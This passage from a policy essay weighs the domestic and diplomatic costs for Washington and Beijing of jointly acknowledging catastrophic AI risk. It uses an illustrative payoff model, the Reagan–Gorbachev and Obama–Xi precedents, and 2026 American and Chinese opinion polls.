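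A vague sentence is much more useful if it comes with people assigned to define it, a date, and a real case to start from. For the September talks, the Center for American Progress suggested starting with the Hugging Face attack. It wanted the American delegation to open with a technical briefing on the attack and take questions from the Chinese. The two sides could then have tried to agree on whether it was a genuine security threat.

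## The costs of acknowledging alone and together

Careful wording can make a statement about AI catastrophe easier to sign, but a government will sign only if it expects to gain more than it loses. When a rival government signs too, some losses shrink, others stay the same or grow, and a few new ones appear.

### What changes when both governments speak

Of the costs of acknowledging the risk, joint acknowledgment would most reduce each country's fear of being the only one to slow down. If Trump and Xi both said that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, American and Chinese companies would both face pressure to take more care, and neither country would fall behind just because its leader had spoken. The pressure would be greater in the United States, though, because legislators, plaintiffs and newspapers would quote the president's words for years, while few people in China could use Xi's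 statement to make a company do anything. Chinese officials would object that an equal slowdown preserves America's lead.

The fear of giving foreigners leverage shrinks somewhat if both governments acknowledge the risk together. Washington could still cite Xi's signature when it restricted chips, but Beijing could cite Trump's whenever an American company released a risky model. That leverage was probably never large, since Washington keeps tightening its chip rules without waiting for China to acknowledge the risk.

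Acknowledging the risk together would not reduce the fear of domestic regulation, and for Washington it may increase it. Opponents of a frontier AI law often say that China would not accept similar limits, which would be much harder to argue if Xi had just signed the same warning. A joint statement could therefore make an American law more likely than a statement by Trump alone. In Beijing, a signed pledge would help the officials who write safety standards argue with those responsible for growth, but the party would still decide what to do about it. The rules might also do less harm than officials fear. Sheehan says China has the world's most extensive AI regulations and that they did not dramatically slow innovation.

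Acknowledging the risk together creates new political problems, starting with looking soft. A president who warns Americans about AI on his own may annoy the industry, but one who does it beside Xi also has to explain why he trusts the Chinese Communist Party.

Status is another concern. In 2013 Xi proposed a "new type of great power relations" to President Obama. Obama's officials used the phrase for a while, then dropped it, partly because it seemed to put the two countries on the same level. Trump seems less bothered by that. In October 2025 he announced a meeting with Xi by posting that "the G2" would soon convene. Equal standing mostly benefits Beijing, although it weakens China's claim to speak for developing countries against the great powers.

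The last problem that joint acknowledgment adds is verification. Nobody asks a government to prove a warning it gives its own people, but when two rivals make a promise together, each wants to check that the other is keeping it. Sullivan explains why this is harder with AI than with missiles. Inspectors can count warheads, but they can't count algorithms or discover everything each one can do. They also have long experience telling nuclear power programs from weapons programs, whereas the same AI model can do medical research and help someone kill people. And American AI belongs to several competing companies, so the government would have to promise access to systems it doesn't own.

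These are rough judgments of how the costs fall:

| Cost | Washington alone | Washington jointly | Beijing alone | Beijing jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing down while the rival continues | High | Low, if each can check the other | High | Low, but the American lead stays |
| Giving foreigners leverage | Low | Lower | Moderate | Lower, though Washington still controls the chips |
| Domestic rules | Moderate | The same or higher | Low, since the party chooses the rules | About the same |
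| Looking soft on a rival | Low | Moderate or high | Low | Low or moderate |
| Treating the rival as an equal | None | Moderate | None | A gain |
| Demands for verification | None | Moderate | None | High |

### An example with invented numbers

A little arithmetic shows how these costs interact. The units below are invented and measure nothing. Suppose that, for either government, new regulation costs 2, the handicap in the race costs 3 and lost leverage costs 1. A government that speaks alone pays all of them:

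−2 − 3 − 1 = −6

If the two governments speak together, the handicap and the lost leverage roughly disappear, and the example rounds both down to zero. Regulation still costs 2. Looking soft on a rival now costs 2 as well, but cooperation against the danger brings 5:

5 − 2 − 2 = 1

If both stay silent, each gets 0. Speaking together is therefore slightly better than silence, and speaking alone is much worse.

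That isn't enough to make a joint statement hold, because each government also has to consider staying silent while the other speaks. Call the gain from doing so *g*. One government's results are then:

| | The other speaks | The other stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| This government speaks | 1 | −6 |
| This government stays silent | *g* | 0 |

If *g* is 1 or less, neither government has a reason to back out when it expects the other to acknowledge the risk. If *g* is more than 1, each does better by keeping quiet, whatever the other does, so neither makes the statement.

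The size of *g* depends on the race. If one country gains exactly what the other loses, then *g* equals the handicap of 3 and a joint statement is hopeless. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, often hears similar reasoning from people who worry about AI safety, who say that America can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. Sheehan told Thompson that this dilemma is real but doubted that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a "decisive strategic advantage". He said nuclear security specialists have a hard time accepting that idea. If he is right, the loss from falling behind is less than 3, and the other side's gain is smaller too.

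For Beijing, *g* may also include the benefit of safety work done by American laboratories. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and expect to benefit from what American laboratories learn about alignment and security. If so, China gains from American candor without having to say anything itself.

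Even when *g* is small, silence is stable, because a government that speaks alone gets −6. If *g* is 0, a government that must decide before it knows what the other will do should speak only if it puts the chance that the other will speak at about 86 percent or higher. If *g* is 1, it has to be certain. Few officials in either capital are that sure the other government will speak.

A signed text avoids this problem because it takes effect only when both governments have signed, so neither speaks alone. But after signing, each can again be tempted to do nothing while the other takes its promise seriously, which creates the demand for verification.

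Now suppose that looking soft costs 4 instead of 2:

5 − 2 − 4 = −1

Both governments now prefer silence, even if each is sure that the other will keep its word. Better verification wouldn't help, because the obstacle is domestic. Cooperation would have to be worth more than 6 before either government signed. A higher cost of regulation has a similar effect. If the cost of looking soft were 2 again, but a joint statement raised the cost of regulation from 2 to 3, signing would yield 0, the same as silence.

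In reality, the payoffs would differ between the two capitals. If Washington loses 4 by looking soft and Beijing loses only 1, a joint statement is worth −1 to Washington and 2 to Beijing. Beijing could then also offer something, such as purchases of American farm goods, that is worth more than 1 to Washington and sets Beijing back less than 2. This might work, but it would make safety part of a trade deal.

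The example understates the case for acknowledging the risk alone, because it gives a government that does so no benefit. Such a government might hire the right experts and write emergency plans sooner. The value of 5 for cooperation also depends on a guess about the probability of catastrophe. Analysts told ABC News that an extinction event would devastate both countries but disagreed about how likely one is, and someone who thinks the danger is a hoax would replace the 5 with about zero.

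### Negotiating at home and abroad

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) describes international negotiation as a game that leaders play on two levels at once. They bargain with other governments, but they also need approval at home for any deal, either formally, as when the Senate votes on a treaty, or informally, from voters, agencies and their own party. Putnam calls the range of agreements a leader could get approved at home the leader's "win-set". Two governments can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

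Putnam opens with the 1978 Bonn summit of rich democracies, where West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise to world levels. In each government, a minority already wanted the policy but could not get it adopted. Foreign pressure and the other countries' concessions gave that minority enough influence to win.

A joint statement on AI could work in a similar way. Some American officials reportedly monitor the risk of runaway systems, and some people in China's policy community privately worry about frontier risks. Each group could cite the other government's signature in its own internal debates. Both groups would welcome that and their opponents would not, so only the opponents would count "regulation" as a loss.

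Foreign pressure can also shrink a win-set. Dario Amodei's September essay asked the world for a slowdown but also attacked the Chinese Communist Party, which would have made it harder for a Chinese official who favored a slowdown to say so. A narrow win-set can be useful in bargaining. Trump can tell Xi that Congress would never accept a certain sentence, and Xi can say much the same about his party, whose internal disagreements outsiders can't verify.

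Leaders known for toughness are thought to find it easier to win support for an agreement with a rival. The usual example is Richard Nixon, a lifelong anticommunist who went to China in 1972. *The Ratification Premium*, a paper on arms control, accepts the core of this idea but argues that dovish presidents can overcome their disadvantage by making deals with other politicians. Barack Obama did this in 2010 by promising more than $80 billion for the nuclear weapons complex while seeking Senate approval for an arms treaty with Russia.

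By this logic Trump, who has spent years denouncing China over trade, could sign a warning with Xi at less political risk than a Democrat. But he also praises Xi warmly, and his reputation as a hawk is mixed. In a March 2026 Pew survey, 60 percent of Americans lacked confidence in his handling of China, according to Axios' *Americans grow a bit friendlier toward China* (2026).

### Geneva, 1985

On November 21, 1985, at the end of their first summit, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev issued a joint statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". It is a well-known case of two rivals acknowledging a catastrophic risk together.

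Before Reagan and Gorbachev jointly stated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought," Reagan had told Americans so on his own, in a radio address in April 1982 and again in his State of the Union address in January 1984. This did him little political harm. He was in the middle of a large military buildup, so hardly anyone could call him weak, and he won 49 states that November.

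The domestic argument in 1985 was about the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield. Shortly before the summit, newspapers published a letter in which Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged Reagan not to accept limits on it. Many conservatives feared that Reagan would trade the program away, and were relieved when he did not. His Gallup approval rating stayed above 60 percent. In Moscow, Gorbachev reported on the summit to the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet legislature, which approved the results without public dissent.

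Reagan ran into political trouble when he moved from statements to arms limits. In December 1987 he and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's sites. The conservative activist Howard Phillips called Reagan a "useful idiot" for Soviet propaganda. The Senate still approved the treaty, 93 to 5.

The two governments kept building weapons after agreeing to the sentence, even though they also promised in the same statement not to seek military superiority. This offers some reassurance to Americans who think admitting a danger means losing a race. But saying that a nuclear war would be a disaster for everyone helped to justify keeping nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Admitting that people could lose control of frontier AI gives no such reason to build it, and the pressure would fall on private companies. China has at least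 accepted the nuclear sentence, which it repeated with the four other recognized nuclear powers in January 2022.

### Beijing, 2014

The climate announcement that Obama and Xi made in Beijing in November 2014 is politically closer to AI. In it, the two governments called climate change "one of the greatest threats facing humanity", so they have named a catastrophic risk together before. The same phrase about AI would reach the fourth level of the scale of official statements.

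Each government announced its own nonbinding target. The United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 26 to 28 percent from their 2005 level by 2025. China would stop its carbon dioxide emissions from rising by around 2030 and try to do so sooner.

Obama's opponents replied with a version of the race argument. Republicans had won the Senate eight days earlier, and their leader, Mitch McConnell, said the deal "requires the Chinese to do nothing at all for 16 years" while American rules were hurting his state. Even with China in the deal, critics could charge that only America would suffer, because the two countries had promised different things by different dates. Obama's administration completed its main rule on power plants in 2015, the Supreme Court suspended it in February 2016, and in 2017 Trump announced the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement.

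Opponents of AI regulation have reason to remember this, because the joint announcement accompanied a push for domestic rules, as they would expect. But those rules were already on the way before the Beijing announcement, and they did not survive, so the announcement neither caused nor protected them.

Xi met no visible opposition. His target allowed emissions to grow for about another 16 years, which suited the party's belief that development comes first. Cutting coal use also helped reduce the smog that was angering city residents. The text acknowledged "different national circumstances", diplomatic language for expecting less of poorer countries. Beijing could accept a frank statement about a threat to humanity when the attached obligations matched its existing plans.

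### What American voters say

Surveys in 2026 suggest that an American president would lose little public support by warning about AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. About 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, another September survey, also found that Americans wanted slower development but not an end to it.

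In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52 percent of respondents said they worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent said they worried more about autonomous agents, when asked to choose between the two. Official talk of misuse therefore matches the public's main concern, though a third of the country is a large audience for a warning about loss of control.

Rules are popular too. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86 percent favored independent safety standards even if they slowed development. In a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory standards and that 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Balara (2026) reported a Fox News poll in which 77 percent of registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely or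 very urgent, although slightly more of them assigned a great deal of responsibility for it to the industry (54 percent) than to the federal government (51 percent). So when Republican officials treat regulation as harmful, they must mean that it would hurt companies, conflict with their own principles and perhaps hurt their donors, since it can't be losing them votes overall.

Support falls when a question mentions China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll taken in mid-September, at the height of the argument over Amodei's essay. It found that 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on slowing down and perhaps falling behind. The Russian state agency Sputnik reported that 43 percent would accept falling behind other countries for the sake of safety and 37 percent would take the risk to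 stay ahead. That six-point margin compares with 77 points in the Quinnipiac question on safety standards, which did not name a rival. The questions differ in other ways, but the race argument evidently persuades many people who also fear AI.

The argument that regulation would let China take the lead in AI doesn't persuade everyone. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research. When asked to choose, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China took the lead, and more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. In the firm's 2025 survey, most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down.

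Americans also see the AI race differently from their politicians. In June, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 36 percent thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12 percent thought the United States was. Some of those who put China ahead might resist any slowdown because they think America is already losing. Others might welcome a joint slowdown because it would bind China too.

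Pew Research Center found that 54 percent of Republicans thought it extremely or very important for America to lead in AI, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. Trump's own voters are the most likely to punish him for appearing to give up that lead.

### Cooperating with China

Whether cooperation itself looks soft depends on the audience. In July 2025 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that a majority of Americans favored cooperation and engagement with Beijing. Zhang (2025), in *Popular support*, an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, reports the council's figure as 53 percent, up from 40 percent a year earlier. Beijing has an interest in publicizing such numbers, but they come from an American survey.

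Republicans were still focused on limiting China's rise. In a survey before Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026, six in ten wanted less trade with China even if it meant higher costs for Americans, and seven in ten wanted to limit the number of Chinese students, according to OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026). Axios reported that only 17 percent of all Americans trusted Xi to do the right thing in world affairs.

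Distrust extends to Chinese companies. In a May poll by the conservative think tank American Compass, 70 percent of Americans, including 64 percent of Democrats, thought the Chinese Communist Party controls both China's private companies and its military, so that helping one can help the other. A president who said that Chinese AI companies would keep a safety promise would meet skepticism from Republicans and Democrats, so a joint statement without verification would be easy to attack.

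These surveys asked about AI rules, the AI race and relations with China, so any prediction of how voters would react to a warning signed by both Trump and Xi is a guess. Nationally, the results are closer to the example's lower cost of looking soft, 2, than to its higher cost, 4. For Republican primary voters, 4 may be closer.

### The midterms and Congress

Just before Americans voted for a new Congress on November 3, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a poll in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, cited in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), most voters said Congress and the administration were not taking AI risks seriously enough.

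Neither party had turned this into a clear advantage. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported in mid-September that voters trusted Republicans slightly more on AI. Three weeks later, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 23 percent of adults trusted Democrats more, 21 percent trusted Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. Interviews for that survey began the day Xi spoke about human control at the White House. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that about eight in ten adults said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. The same poll found that 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

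Democrats won control of Congress, but the result can't be read as a verdict on AI because voters were also angry about the war in Iran and the cost of living. It still changes Trump's calculation. From January, Democratic congressional leaders who already want to slow AI development would quote any presidential warning in hearings and bills. Trump could veto those bills, so a warning would be more likely to lead to a long public argument than a law. He keeps most of his freedom in foreign policy, where the executive branch "still pulls the levers", according to a Carnegie Endowment commentary on the new Congress.

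Any president has a strong reason to prefer a joint statement to a treaty, because a treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate and a statement would not need a vote.

Both parties in Congress criticize China. In January 2023 the House voted 365 to 65 to create a special committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, objected in July 2025 when the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China. His objection suggests that critics would check a joint statement on AI mainly for concessions on chips, and might tolerate one that made no concessions.

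Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, shows why acknowledging the danger together can be harder than doing it alone. He sponsors the Senate bill that names loss of control, and in 2025 he also introduced a bill to cut AI ties between the United States and China. He would probably welcome an official American warning but might well oppose the same warning if it were issued jointly with Xi. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who has argued that regulation would cause America to lose its lead, might dislike both.

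### What is known of Chinese opinion

Much less is known about opinion in China, where pollsters can't freely ask about the leadership's policies and respondents may answer cautiously. The best recent survey, run by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center in spring 2025, covered views of the United States, not AI risk. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, reports that only 17 percent of Chinese respondents saw the United States as a friend, but a majority wanted Beijing to both cooperate with it and contain its power. In China Focus' *Threat and Opportunity*, 83 percent called the United States a threat because of its position on Taiwan.

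A joint statement that treated China as America's equal would probably please the Chinese public. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* found that 90 percent of Chinese respondents wanted their country to play an active part in the world, compared with 60 percent of Americans. Xi could also present the statement as proof that Washington can't manage AI without him.

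Chinese people are far more optimistic about AI than Americans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of respondents in China thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the population as a whole, so the true gap may be smaller. Xi is under little popular pressure to warn about AI, and a warning might puzzle citizens who have heard for years that AI will make them richer.

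Expert opinion is moving faster. Thorbecke cites a Concordia AI finding that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. This shows that more researchers are working on the danger, but it is weak evidence of what people in the security ministry, the planning commission and the companies think. They would have to live with whatever Xi signed and could make a joint statement politically damaging for him. Outsiders learn their views mainly from private conversations.
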